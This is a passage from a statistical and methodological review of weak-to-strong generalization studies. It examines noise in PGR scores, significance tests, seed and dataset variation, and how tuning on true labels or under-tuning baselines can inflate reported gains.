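Two of the new methods use true labels that naive fine-tuning does not use. Both papers say so, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues argue that true labels are plentiful for well-studied benchmarks. Still, any gain over naive fine-tuning may come from the extra labels as well as from how the method uses them.

In one experiment, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trained the student on the ARC classification task alongside the weak labels, but never used the classifier to replace or adjust a weak label. With Qwen 1.8B as supervisor, this gained 1.5 points over naive fine-tuning on average, compared with 2.5 for the complete method. About 60% of the gain therefore appeared without any label selection.

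The trust function needs more help, in the form of true labels. For chess, these labels come from the same collection of puzzles as the student's training data, so anyone who has them could train the student on them directly. The main tables include no such baseline. For general knowledge, the labels come from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the filter then scores questions from five other datasets. The obvious baseline here, a student trained on MMLU itself, is also missing.

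The naive baseline in *Trust Functions* is also weaker than it could be. The naive student trained on a random sample the same size as the filtered set, which is a fair way to compare two selection rules. But in practice, someone who decides against filtering would train on all the weak labels, and the extra data might make up for some of the labels' errors.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe their results as near-lossless, based on the share of the improvement from true labels that a method recovers. They measure that improvement from the untrained student's score, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's. The choice matters most when the student is already far better than its supervisor. With OLMo 2 1B supervising the 13B model on general knowledge, the supervisor scored 43.1%, the untrained student 73.8% and the student trained on true labels 81.2%. Naive fine-tuning reached 74.7%, which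 is a recovery of 12% on their measure but a PGR of 83%. The trust function reached 80.9%, a recovery of 96% and a PGR of 99%. Their measure is arguably more informative here, because the untrained student would already have a PGR of 81%. But readers can't compare recovery on this measure directly with the percentages from OpenAI or EleutherAI.

### Real progress or favorable selection?

The simplest explanation for the pattern is that the new methods are better. Researchers have had several years to learn from the failures of earlier corrections, and some of the new methods rely on stronger signals, most clearly the trust function. On the five general-knowledge datasets, the Qwen3 0.6B supervisor answered about 53% of test questions correctly, but about 98% of the labels that the trust function kept were right. EleutherAI's filters removed only a tenth of the data and often relied on inaccurate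 probes, so their failure is weak evidence against a filter this accurate.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also checked whether the filter helped only by choosing easy examples, a weakness of OpenAI's confidence thresholding. They drew random chess puzzles with the same spread of difficulty as the filtered set and left the weak labels unfiltered. Training on these puzzles raised accuracy by almost three points for students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but lowered it by one to two points for those with 8 and 14 billion. The filter itself helped students of all four sizes, so easier puzzles can't explain the whole gain.

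Reverse KL has been tested by researchers with no stake in its success. It was a baseline in the paper that introduced selective training, and apparently it was not tuned. It still beat naive fine-tuning in all six comparisons, by a modest average of 1.1 points, which is the best record of any older loss in that paper's tables.

The other explanation is that inventors give their own methods more attention, as Boulesteix and Eugster warned, and publish mainly when they win. Suppose researchers try twenty worthless variants, each with a 50% chance of beating the baseline in each of six comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, there is about a 27% chance that at least one variant wins all six. Comparisons that share a student or a dataset tend to give similar results, which makes winning all six even more likely.

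This kind of luck can't plausibly produce 20 wins out of 20 with an average gain of three points. The true labels and the small naive training set are more serious alternative explanations for the trust function's gains. Luck is a more plausible explanation for the gains from Xu and colleagues' new loss. They chose among four settings, and the loss still beat naive fine-tuning by less than 0.2 points in half of the comparisons in their main table.

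The adaptive confidence loss fits the pessimistic explanation. It was proposed as an improvement on the confidence loss, but in each of two later papers it beat naive fine-tuning in only 2 of 6 comparisons. The original gains may have been partly luck, the loss may not transfer to other tasks, or later researchers may have run it with poor settings, and these results can't distinguish between the three.

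The difference between inventors' results and neutral ones doesn't measure inventors' bias, because the tests aren't comparable. Neither OpenAI nor EleutherAI tested trust functions, CLIP category vectors or selective training, and the method papers use different models, datasets and measures. In the tables, the older corrections rarely beat naive fine-tuning as consistently when other researchers test them as new methods do when their inventors test them. To find out why, a group with no stake in the outcome would have to test the new methods, giving each equal tuning and the same access to true labels.

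One result suggests that such a test would also need many repeated runs. The paper that proposed selective training also reports results for a reduced version, which drops the classifier and keeps only the adjustment towards similar questions. With the paper's settings, this adjustment can move a weak label by at most 0.1, so it can reverse only labels within about 0.06 of one half. Yet accuracy rose by 1.8 points on SciQ and 1.4 on BoolQ, and didn't change on CosmosQA. Either very small changes to the labels have a large effect on accuracy, or two runs of nearly the same method can differ by more than a point.

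## How much of a difference can come from the dataset or the random seed?

The average gains in the method papers ranged from about one to four points of accuracy, and two runs of the same method can differ by a point or more. PGR magnifies such differences when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. If the supervisor's accuracy is 0.80, one extra point of student accuracy raises PGR by about 0.08 when the ceiling is 0.92, and by 0.50 when it is 0.82.

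### The noise in a single PGR score

All three scores in the PGR formula contain some error. The test set is a finite sample, and training depends on a random seed, the number that determines choices such as the order of the examples. Let s, c and w be the standard errors (the typical sizes of these errors) for the student, the ceiling and the weak supervisor. If the errors are independent and small compared with the gap, then

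variance of PGR ≈ [s² + PGR² · c² + (1 − PGR)² · w²] / (ceiling − weak supervisor)²

An error in the student's score has full weight because it changes only the numerator of PGR. An error in the ceiling changes only the denominator, so its effect is proportional to PGR and is zero when PGR is 0. The supervisor's score appears in both, so an error in it matters most when PGR is near 0 and cancels out when PGR is 1. Halving the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling doubles the standard error of PGR, because the variance is divided by the squared gap.

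Suppose all three standard errors are one point and PGR is 0.5. With the gap of 0.12, the standard error of PGR is about 0.10. With the gap of 0.02, it is about 0.61, which makes PGR useless. The formula is also unreliable in the second case, because one-point errors in the scores could easily shrink the gap to almost nothing or reverse its sign.

The errors aren't fully independent. All three models usually answer the same test questions, so if those happen to be easy, all three scores rise together and PGR stays the same. The formula therefore overstates the noise from the test set. A lucky training run for the supervisor also gives the student better labels, so those two scores tend to move together.

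In the image experiment by Burns and colleagues, the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling was 7.1 points for one student, which had a PGR of 58%, and 18.3 points for the other, which had a PGR of 42%. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. If we treat these errors as independent, the standard error is about 8 percentage points for the higher PGR and 3 for the lower, before accounting for variation between training seeds.

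### Averaging over datasets

Averaging should reduce the noise, but the result depends on what is averaged. Suppose a new method gains one point of accuracy on four datasets with a gap of 0.12 and loses two points on a fifth with a gap of 0.02. Four common summaries give different answers:

| Summary | Change |
|---|---|
| Mean change in PGR | −0.13 |
| Median change in PGR | +0.08 |
| Mean change in accuracy | +0.004 |
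| Total change in accuracy divided by total gap | +0.04 |

The mean PGR is negative because the fifth dataset contributes −1.0, twelve times as much as any of the others, even though it has the smallest gap to recover and the noisiest score. Mean accuracy counts a percentage point equally on every dataset, which is easier to interpret but ignores how much room each dataset left for improvement. Dividing the total gain by the total gap is a compromise that weights each dataset's PGR in proportion to its gap.

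The median resists extreme values, and Burns and colleagues used it for the results in their main text. But the median PGR can rise even when PGR falls on most datasets. If PGR on three datasets goes from 0.10, 0.25 and 0.90 to 0.05, 0.80 and 0.85, the median rises from 0.25 to 0.80 although two of the three got worse. In OpenAI's experiments, the confidence loss did help on most datasets, but the medians alone could not have shown that.

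Averages from the same experiments can be misleading. When Burns and colleagues wrote the weak label into each prompt, so the student could simply copy it, the mean PGR with the confidence loss was 0.046 ± 0.108. They describe this as an improvement on the baseline's 0.002, but the uncertainty is more than twice the mean.

Researchers also have to decide which datasets to leave out. EleutherAI excludes a dataset if all three models score above 0.999, which is sensible but only catches the extreme cases. A dataset where the supervisor scores 0.990 and the ceiling scores 0.995 would stay in, and a change of 0.001 in the student's score would move its PGR by 0.2. The plotting code that Burns and colleagues released instead excludes a pair of models if the supervisor beats the ceiling. This removes negative gaps but keeps tiny positive ones, so if the two models are really equal, whether the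 pair is included depends on chance.

A safer rule would set a minimum gap of several standard errors before anyone looks at the students' scores. Dropping cases because of the students' results is more dangerous. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which studied 15 of OpenAI's text datasets, removed several weak supervisors after finding that training on their labels sometimes made students worse. Its remaining results therefore describe the cases where weak-to-strong training tends to work.

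### How strong is a result of 16 out of 21?

The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of EleutherAI's 21 datasets. EleutherAI ran two one-sided tests, which gave p-values of .135 and .079. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable if the method makes no difference. EleutherAI didn't report a sign test, but one calculated from the win count gives a p-value of about .013.

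The paired t-test (p = .135) checks whether the mean difference is above zero, given how much the differences vary between datasets. The mean gain was only about 1.1 times its standard error. The 95% interval runs from a loss 0.8 times the size of the observed gain to a gain 2.8 times its size, so the true average effect could be harmful, zero or considerably larger than the observed gain.

**The Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p = .079)** ranks the differences by size, ignoring direction, and tests whether the wins make up more of the total rank than expected by chance. Larger losses count for more, but a huge loss counts only slightly more than a large one. EleutherAI interprets this as a test of the median, which is correct if the differences are symmetric around their median, but not if there are many small gains and a few large losses.

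**The sign test (p = .013)** does not use the size of the differences. Its p-value is the probability that a fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses. The sign test is the most direct test of whether the method helps on more than half of datasets like these.

The tests disagree because the drops in performance were larger than the typical gain. If the confidence loss did worse on all five remaining datasets, a Wilcoxon p-value of .079 implies that those five differences had an average rank of about 15, with differences ranked by size from 1 to 21. If the drops had been of ordinary size, their average rank would have been 11 and the p-value about .02. This suggests that the confidence loss helped a little on most datasets and hurt more on a few. EleutherAI doesn't specify whether it tested differences in PGR or in ROC AUC. If it used PGR, narrow gaps between weak and strong performance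 may have exaggerated some of the drops.

Quoting only the sign test would make the evidence look stronger than it is. EleutherAI tried seven changes to training. If all seven were useless and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would give a p-value of .013 or lower is about 9%. The usual conservative correction, multiplying the p-value by the number of tests, also gives about .09. Choosing the most favorable of three tests on the same data weakens the result further.

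This correction may be too harsh, because it treats the confidence loss as one of seven equal candidates when OpenAI had already singled it out. EleutherAI was therefore partly checking an earlier claim. But OpenAI's results gave little reason to expect a benefit at this model size.

The sign test is also sensitive to a few close results. If one of the 16 wins had been a loss, the p-value would be .039, and if two had been, it would be .095. Counting the two versions of SciQ as one dataset would give 15 wins out of 20 and a p-value of .021, assuming both versions were wins. EleutherAI fairly concludes that the evidence for a typical benefit is weak, though the sweep doesn't show that the benefit is zero.

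### Four sources of variation

Two scores can differ because of the dataset, the pair of models, the data split or the training seed. The studies provide a good deal of evidence about the first two and much less about the other two.

| Study | Datasets | Model pairs | Runs of each combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues (text) | 22 | Many | No number given with the main results |
| EleutherAI | 21 | 1 | No repeats reported |
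| *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* | 15 | 12 | 1 |
| Mallen and Belrose | 3 | 1 | 3 seeds |

Burns and colleagues plotted results for each of the 22 datasets, and the results differ greatly between datasets. For confidentiality, however, they replaced the datasets' names with numbers in random order. Other researchers therefore can't check whether the confidence loss helps on the same datasets in their experiments as in OpenAI's. That check would be one of the best ways to separate real differences between datasets from luck.

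OpenAI's error bars for its early-stopping results on text combine variation between model pairs with variation between tasks. They don't measure how much a result would vary across repeated runs with the same pair and task. Testing more model pairs doesn't replace testing more datasets, because a quirk of one dataset can affect every pair tested on it.

The best evidence on data splits comes from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which randomly split each training set into halves and found that about 10% of a model's test predictions could change depending on which half's true labels it was trained on. The effect on accuracy is much smaller, because some predictions change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. With 5,000 test questions, 10% is 500 changed answers. If each is equally likely to go either way, independently of the rest, the net change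 is typically about 22 answers, or 0.45 percentage points. The true figure may be larger, because one training run can shift many related answers in the same direction.

Burns and colleagues checked their released code against the paper using several training seeds and large gaps between models, but they don't report how many seeds they used or how much the results varied between them. The code's main scripts use seed 0 by default.

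In this code, the seed affects training and also determines which examples the program samples from the dataset and how it divides them between supervisor and student. The spread between seeds therefore combines the effects of sampling, splitting and training. Repeating a seed doesn't guarantee the same result. According to a comment in the plotting code, models sometimes ran on different hardware and gave slightly different scores.

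The default test size can matter even more. The original script used only 200 test examples, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points at 85% accuracy. Most of the gains in the method papers would be hard to detect with that much noise. The later script uses up to 10,000 examples, which can cut the standard error to about 0.4 points.

Research outside weak-to-strong training suggests that seed noise depends on the dataset. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the starting weights and the order of the training examples contributed about equally to it. The spread was widest on small datasets, and on two of them, training often failed, leaving the model little better than one that always gives the most common answer. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), changing the seed shifted an image classifier's accuracy by more than a percentage point, even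 after long training. But *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites an earlier test on ImageNet in which the best and worst of 50 seeds differed by only half a point.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, measured the spread over three seeds on each of eight datasets. The standard deviation ranged from 12% to 43% of the average score, so a single allowance for seed noise would not suit all eight. It would be equally unsuitable for a weak-to-strong sweep, where the student may have six times as many training examples on one dataset as on another. Mallen and Belrose's spread of two or three points between seeds is a reasonable warning for small training sets, but it can't be applied to all 21 of EleutherAI's datasets.

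### Which datasets gain the most?

If datasets differ so much, it would help to know in advance where weak-to-strong training will work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* proposes that a student gains more when its mistakes differ from its supervisor's. For plain yes-or-no predictions, its measure of similarity reduces to

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

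where chance agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would show if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the untrained student 75%. By chance, they would both be right on 52.5% of questions and both wrong on 7.5%, which makes 60%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.40, or 0.5. The full measure also takes the models' probabilities into account.

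The researchers trained students for 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets, 180 runs in all. The similarity of the two models before weak-to-strong training had a correlation of −0.85 with the student's gain, so students gained most where the two models made different mistakes. Much of this correlation reflects how accurate the two models were to begin with, and it fell to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap. Judging roughly by the squared correlations, similarity accounts for about 72% of the variation in gains on its own, but only about 12% of what remains once the accuracy gap is taken into account.

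Even that smaller correlation is less certain than its p-value implies. The reported value is below .01, which is what we would expect if all 180 runs were independent. But the researchers also found that similarity depends mostly on the task and varies little between model pairs, so the 12 runs on each dataset are nearly repeats. If there are only 15 independent observations, one per dataset, a correlation of −0.35 has a p-value of about .2. The unadjusted correlation of −0.85 would still be significant.

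The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. Like Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the study measures gains from the student's own starting score, here with only a newly trained output layer. On average, this initial student scored 75.1%, the supervisor 79.2%, the student after weak-to-strong training 82.5% and the ceiling 86.3%. The student therefore gained 7.4 points on average but beat its supervisor by only 3.3. A dataset can show a large gain simply because the initial student was poor and had more to learn from its supervisor.

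A further analysis explains why different mistakes might help. On questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time, which the researchers attribute to knowledge it already had. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. When both were wrong, the student was right only about 10% of the time, roughly what random variation between training runs would produce. The student apparently learned some things from its supervisor that the ceiling model did not learn from true labels on the same amount of data.

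This makes the ceiling a less natural upper limit. The researchers estimate that a student fully combining both kinds of knowledge would reach 89.2%. The students recovered about 33% of the gap to that limit on average, compared with 46% of the gap to the usual ceiling.

These results help predict where students will improve, but not which training method to use, because every student in the study used the confidence loss and none used naive fine-tuning. The similarity measure also requires the accuracy of both models, which someone without true labels would have to estimate. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) avoids this requirement with a measure based on the models' internal representations. This measure estimates how much the strong model can learn that the weak one cannot, and it predicted performance trends across five text tasks and 52 language models without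 any labels.

### How to detect a small average gain

A study that wants to detect a gain of a point or less should compare methods within matched runs. For each dataset and seed, it would train one supervisor and one ceiling, then give every method the same weak labels, data split, starting weights and order of examples. An unusually good or bad set of labels then affects all the methods, and much of its effect disappears when we subtract one student's score from another's. The difference in PGR is simply

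(new student − naive student) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

so errors in the ceiling and supervisor can still stretch or shrink the difference, but they can't create one where the students score the same. The code from Burns and colleagues already reuses the same weak labels when a user runs two losses with the same seed.

Repeating each comparison with new seeds reduces the remaining noise, but only up to a point. Let σ be the standard deviation of the matched difference between seeds on one dataset, and τ the standard deviation of the method's true effect between datasets. With D independent datasets and R seeds on each,

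variance of the average gain ≈ τ² / D + σ² / (D · R)

More seeds shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. The table shows the effect when τ is 1.5 points and σ is 2 points. These values are illustrative, since no weak-to-strong study has published enough repeated runs to estimate both. The last column gives the true gain that a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect about 80% of the time.

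| Datasets | Seeds per dataset | Standard error (points) | Detectable gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| 21 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.9 |
| 21 | Unlimited | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

Five seeds are clearly better than one, but even with unlimited seeds, a gain of half a point would often go undetected on 21 datasets. The study could also run several training seeds on each of several splits to separate the effect of the split from the effect of training.

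The confidence interval should reflect variation between datasets. One way is to draw datasets at random with replacement, keep all the runs for each one together, recompute the average gain, and repeat thousands of times. Drawing individual runs instead would count 180 runs on 15 datasets as 180 independent pieces of evidence. Closely related datasets, such as the two versions of SciQ, should stay together in the draw. Researchers should also choose the main measure and the rule for dropping datasets before they see the results.

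An interval like this can also support a negative conclusion. If it runs from −0.2 to 0.2 points, the method has little average effect on such datasets, whereas a p-value of .135 could come from a useless method or from a study too small to detect a real gain. If the true average gain and the variation between datasets matched what EleutherAI observed, a t-test with one run per dataset would need about 100 datasets to detect the gain 80% of the time.

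## How can tuning on true labels inflate the reported recovery?

Using more datasets and seeds reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises when researchers use true labels to choose a method's settings. Researchers always have these labels, because every weak-to-strong experiment needs them to score the student. Selection leakage is the use of true labels to choose hyperparameters, checkpoints, seeds or methods when the method is supposed to work without them. Even if the student never trains on a true label, its score then depends on information that a real user of the method would lack.

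### Where true labels can enter

| Choice | How true labels can guide it | What a user without them could do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Try several and keep the one with the highest test score | Reuse a rate that worked on other tasks |
| Weight of an added loss term | The same search | Reuse a weight from other tasks |
| Stopping step | Score every checkpoint and keep the best | Stop on agreement with held-out weak labels, or after a fixed number of steps |
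| Filter size | Drop the share of labels known to be wrong | Guess the supervisor's error rate |
| Class-balance prior | Set a threshold from the true share of yes answers, or balance the data to suit it | Estimate the share from the weak labels |
| Choice of method | Report whichever method scored best on the task | Commit to a method before seeing any scores |

The last row is easy to overlook because no single training run contains a leak. If researchers try ten methods on a task and report the best one as their main result, they have used the true labels to select it, even if they fixed every method's settings in advance.

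### The best of twenty settings

Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of a method, all with a true PGR of 0.50, and reports the highest measured PGR. Each measurement includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the highest of 20 values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The reported PGR would therefore be about 0.59 on average, which overstates the true value by 0.09.

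| Equally good settings tried | Average overstatement of PGR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.13 |

Trying five settings produces more than half the overstatement of trying 20, and going from 20 to 100 adds only about 0.03. The overstatement is smaller when the scores tend to rise and fall together, for instance because every setting is tested on the same questions. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 scores is about 0.07 too high.

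The inflation also depends on whether the researcher picks one setting for all datasets or a separate one for each. Across 21 independent datasets, the noise in a setting's average PGR is only about 0.011, so picking the best of 20 shared settings overstates the average by about 0.02. Picking the best setting separately for each dataset overstates the average by the full 0.09, however many datasets there are.

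A fresh test set removes this kind of overstatement, because a setting's luck in the first evaluation doesn't carry over to the second. But the settings may also really differ. Suppose half of them have a true PGR of 0.40 and the other half 0.60. A user who picks blindly gets 0.50 on average, whereas a researcher with true labels finds a setting that gives 0.60, and a fresh test set will confirm it. That score is accurate for the setting, but a user without true labels has no way to find it. The only remedy is to choose the setting without using true labels from the task.

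### What true-label stopping added at OpenAI

Burns and colleagues measured this effect directly for one choice, when to stop training. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass over the data, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. They compared the final model with the checkpoint that scored best on the true test labels, and they describe choosing a checkpoint this way as cheating.

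On the text tasks, stopping at the step with the best true-label accuracy added about 15 percentage points of PGR over the final model. It added about 10 points over stopping on held-out weak labels, the method used in the main text experiments, so weak-label stopping captured only about a third of the possible benefit. On reward modelling, where the main experiments ran one full pass without early stopping, choosing the step by true labels added about 5 points. Some of these gains are luck from picking the highest of several noisy scores, and Burns and colleagues warn that their best accuracies may be slightly too high for this reason.

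A 10-point gain in PGR is as large as many of the improvements that researchers claim for new methods, and it can combine with other gains. Reward modelling was otherwise the worst setting for Burns and colleagues, but recovery became competitive with their text and chess results when they added generative fine-tuning on the reward-modelling data and used true labels to decide when to stop training. They clearly disclose the stopping rule, but the same result would look like a solution to a reader who didn't know about it.

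Leakage doesn't always favor the new method. On the text tasks, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, stopping on true labels instead of weak ones added about 15 points to the PGR of naive fine-tuning but only about 5 to that of the confidence loss. The confidence loss already kept the student from learning many of the supervisor's errors, so a better stopping step had fewer left to prevent. The table applies those boosts to a made-up case in which, without leakage, the naive student has a PGR of 0.40 and the confidence loss 0.60.

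| Who stops on true labels | Naive | Confidence loss | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Confidence loss only | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Naive only | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Illegitimately tuning both methods on true labels would halve the advantage of the confidence loss. A comparison can therefore treat all methods equally and still be wrong about how they would perform in use.

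These figures also suggest that better stopping could explain only part of OpenAI's headline result. The confidence loss's largest gain was about 55 points, and even a perfect stopping rule would probably have given the naive student only a fraction of that.

### OpenAI's safeguards and their limits

Burns and colleagues chose hyperparameters more carefully than most later researchers did. They tuned only on models smaller than GPT-4, the largest student, and on eight of the 22 text datasets. This approximates a legitimate procedure, since a developer could tune a method on tasks with known answers and use the same settings on a task without them. Their plots identify the eight tuning datasets, so readers can check whether the confidence loss does better on those than on the other 14.

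Excluding 14 of the 22 text tasks from hyperparameter tuning does not fully prevent this inflation. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated students against true labels many times while developing their methods. They say they held out about half of the text tasks, or roughly 11, throughout the project, so they may have consulted a few of the 14 during development without tuning on them. They used the repeated checks to decide which ideas to keep, and they kept the confidence loss but dropped the entropy penalty.

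The hold-out also doesn't cover the choice of method for each kind of task. Burns and colleagues chose a different method for the headline result on each of the three kinds of task after seeing which methods worked on which.

A smaller question is why Burns and colleagues used a higher loss weight for the largest students, since they give no reason. If they really tuned no hyperparameters on GPT-4, they must have extrapolated the weight from smaller students, which would be legitimate.

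The class-balance prior is the clearest use of true labels. The confidence loss's threshold relies on balanced classes, and Burns and colleagues balanced the datasets themselves, which requires knowing the true answers. When they converted multiple-choice questions, they kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In any dataset where one class made up more than 55% of the examples, they randomly dropped examples of that class until the two were equal. The naive student trained on the same balanced data, but its loss didn't rely on the balance. The threshold rule rarely mattered much, so this probably explains only a small part of the gain.

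### When researchers take the clean labels away

Research on learning from wrong labels had the same problem before anyone ran weak-to-strong experiments. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) examined methods for training text models on weak labels from sources such as keyword rules. The inventors of these methods had chosen settings and stopping points using validation sets that often held thousands of true labels, so the methods relied on more than the weak labels they appeared to need.

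Zhu and colleagues ran plain fine-tuning and four more elaborate methods on eight datasets, with five runs of each experiment. They chose the settings in three ways:

- With a clean validation set, every method was more accurate than the weak labels it had learned from, and the elaborate methods usually did best.
- With a validation set labeled by the same rules as the training data, every method barely improved on the weak labels.
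- With settings drawn at random and no validation data, the results were about as good as with the weak validation set. Two of the methods could not run at all in this condition, because they use clean validation data to reweight or correct the training labels.

Tuning on even a few true labels is enough to inflate the reported recovery. In most cases, a handful of clean examples per class made the methods work, and the benefit levelled off at around 30 per class.

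Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model directly on the full clean validation set, without any weak labels, and it beat all the elaborate methods in almost every case. On most classification datasets, ten or twenty clean examples per class were enough to match COSINE, one of the best methods, though COSINE kept its advantage when there were fewer than five per class. On one task, finding the names of people, places and other entities in text, direct fine-tuning needed 400 clean sentences to overtake COSINE, which is only 0.3% of the number of weakly labeled sentences COSINE had used.

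Zhu and colleagues also tested the simplest way to use both kinds of label, which is to fine-tune a model on the weak labels and then on the clean ones. This matched or beat the more elaborate methods, even when those received the same second stage of training. They recommend that any paper whose method needs clean data include this baseline and state how it selected its models. The advice applies to weak-to-strong methods that use true labels, such as the trust function.

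The failure with weak validation may not fully apply to weak-to-strong training. Keyword rules are easy for a language model to reproduce, so a model that copies them scores highly on a validation set labeled by the same rules. The errors of a small language model are harder to copy. In the weak-to-strong experiments, naive students usually beat their supervisors even when researchers used weak labels to decide when to stop training, a better result than plain fine-tuning achieved here.

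### When noisy validation is reliable

There is a theoretical case for trusting validation labels that contain errors. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that a perfect classifier also has the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels, and that any classifier whose noisy accuracy approaches that maximum is close to perfect. The theorem has three conditions:

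1. The chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular example.
2. For each true class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong one.
3. The candidates include a perfect classifier.

The arithmetic is like that for absolute error. In a yes-or-no task in which a fraction e of each class has the wrong label, a student with true accuracy A has

noisy accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) · A

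Noisy accuracy rises with true accuracy A as long as the label error rate e is below one half. With e = 0.2, students with true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 have noisy accuracies of 0.74 and 0.68. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the better student still scores higher.

A noisy validation set can also be fairly small. Chen and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 noisy examples, a classifier's measured accuracy overstates its accuracy on the whole noisy distribution by at most 0.048, with 99% probability. That bound applies to one classifier chosen beforehand. To cover 20 candidates at once with the same probability, the margin must grow to about 0.062. Dividing by 1 − 2e converts this to a margin on true accuracy, which is about 0.10 when e = 0.2. That is too large to distinguish settings that differ by one or two percentage points.

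The theorem doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of imperfect models when the classes have different error rates. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 10% of true noes and 40% of true yeses in a balanced dataset. One student gets 90% of the noes and 60% of the yeses right, for a true accuracy of 75%. Another gets 70% of the noes and 90% of the yeses right, for a true accuracy of 80%. On the noisy labels, the first scores 67% and the second only 62%, because a correct answer matches the noisy label for only 60% of true yeses, compared with 90% of true noes.

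Systematic supervisor errors break the first condition outright, since they depend on the example. Validation on weak labels then rewards agreement with the supervisor's mistakes, as with EleutherAI's stopping rule. Take a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and two checkpoints of the same student:

| Checkpoint | Correct where the supervisor is right | Correct where the supervisor is wrong | True accuracy | Agreement with weak labels |
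|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 95% | 50% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Late | 98% | 30% | 77.6% | 89.6% |

The late checkpoint scores eight points higher on the weak validation labels, although its true accuracy is nearly four points lower. More validation data would make the wrong choice more certain. Real supervisors fall somewhere between this case and random noise, which fits OpenAI's finding that early stopping on weak labels helped, but much less than early stopping on true labels.

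Errors from many people are easier to handle. In *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) tested 13 methods for learning from crowdworkers' labels on 35 datasets, seven variants of each of five collections. They tried 50 settings per method and compared several criteria for choosing among them. Default settings did consistently badly. Selecting with true labels was the most reliable, but criteria that used only the crowd's labels came fairly close. The best of these averaged the rankings from several noisy estimates of accuracy.

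The choice of criterion also changed which methods looked best. On one collection of news articles, the method madl ranked ninth with default settings and first after tuning on true labels, while the method that had ranked first fell to fifth. Across all 35 datasets, some methods did well only when tuned, and others looked better with their defaults. Two studies could therefore test the same methods on the same data and disagree about which is best because they chose settings differently. Of the 15 earlier studies that Herde and colleagues list, nine did not search systematically for settings, and none clearly tuned with noisy labels.

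Herde and colleagues' success with noisy criteria may not carry over to a single supervisor. Different workers make partly different mistakes, so their labels can cancel out each other's errors and reveal who is unreliable, but a weak supervisor gives only one label per example. Herde and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that ordinary validation can mislead when label errors are systematic and concentrated in particular regions of the data.

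### Stopping without validation data

Another option is to decide when to stop training from changes in the student's predictions instead of validation accuracy. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes a rule called Label Wave, which counts the training examples whose predicted class changed since the previous pass over the data. The count falls at first, as the model learns the main patterns, then rises when the model begins to fit wrong labels, because fitting them disturbs its predictions on other examples. The rule smooths the count over several passes and selects the model saved at the smoothed count's first low point.

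Across a wide range of noise levels, networks and training settings, the model Label Wave chose was less than one percentage point less accurate than the best checkpoint picked using true test labels. On a standard image dataset with 40% random label errors, plain training with Label Wave reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 80.3% when 5% of the noisy data was held out for validation and 77.4% when 30% was. Part of this advantage comes from training on all the data, but when Yuan and colleagues compared the two signals on subsets of the same size, prediction changes still tracked true accuracy better than noisy validation did.

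Label Wave would be a natural addition to a weak-to-strong sweep because it uses neither true labels nor agreement with the supervisor, but it would need some adaptation. Nearly all the tests used image classifiers trained for many passes, whereas weak-to-strong students often make only one to three passes and can start to deteriorate during the first. The count would therefore have to run every few hundred steps, which requires extra predictions on the training set. It is also unclear whether a student that learns a simple systematic error goes through the same unstable phase. If the error is as easy to learn as the task, the student may learn both at once, and the count would have no low point in between.

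### An under-tuned baseline gives the same illusion

Leakage inflates a new method's score, but leaving the baseline's score too low can create the same apparent gain. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the effect can be. They tested ten noise-handling methods and plain cross-entropy on seven datasets. For each method, including cross-entropy, they report accuracy at the best epoch (pass over the training data) according to true test labels, at the epoch chosen by a noisy validation set, and averaged over the last few epochs. The table shows three of their comparisons.

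| Data and errors | Method | Best epoch | Noisily validated | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, 50% random | Plain cross-entropy | 93.8 | 93.0 | 52.3 |
| | Co-teaching | 92.8 | 87.7 | 82.8 |
| Tissue slides, 50% dependent on the image | Plain cross-entropy | 76.6 | 76.3 | 56.5 |
| | Co-teaching | 91.9 | 89.6 | 86.5 |
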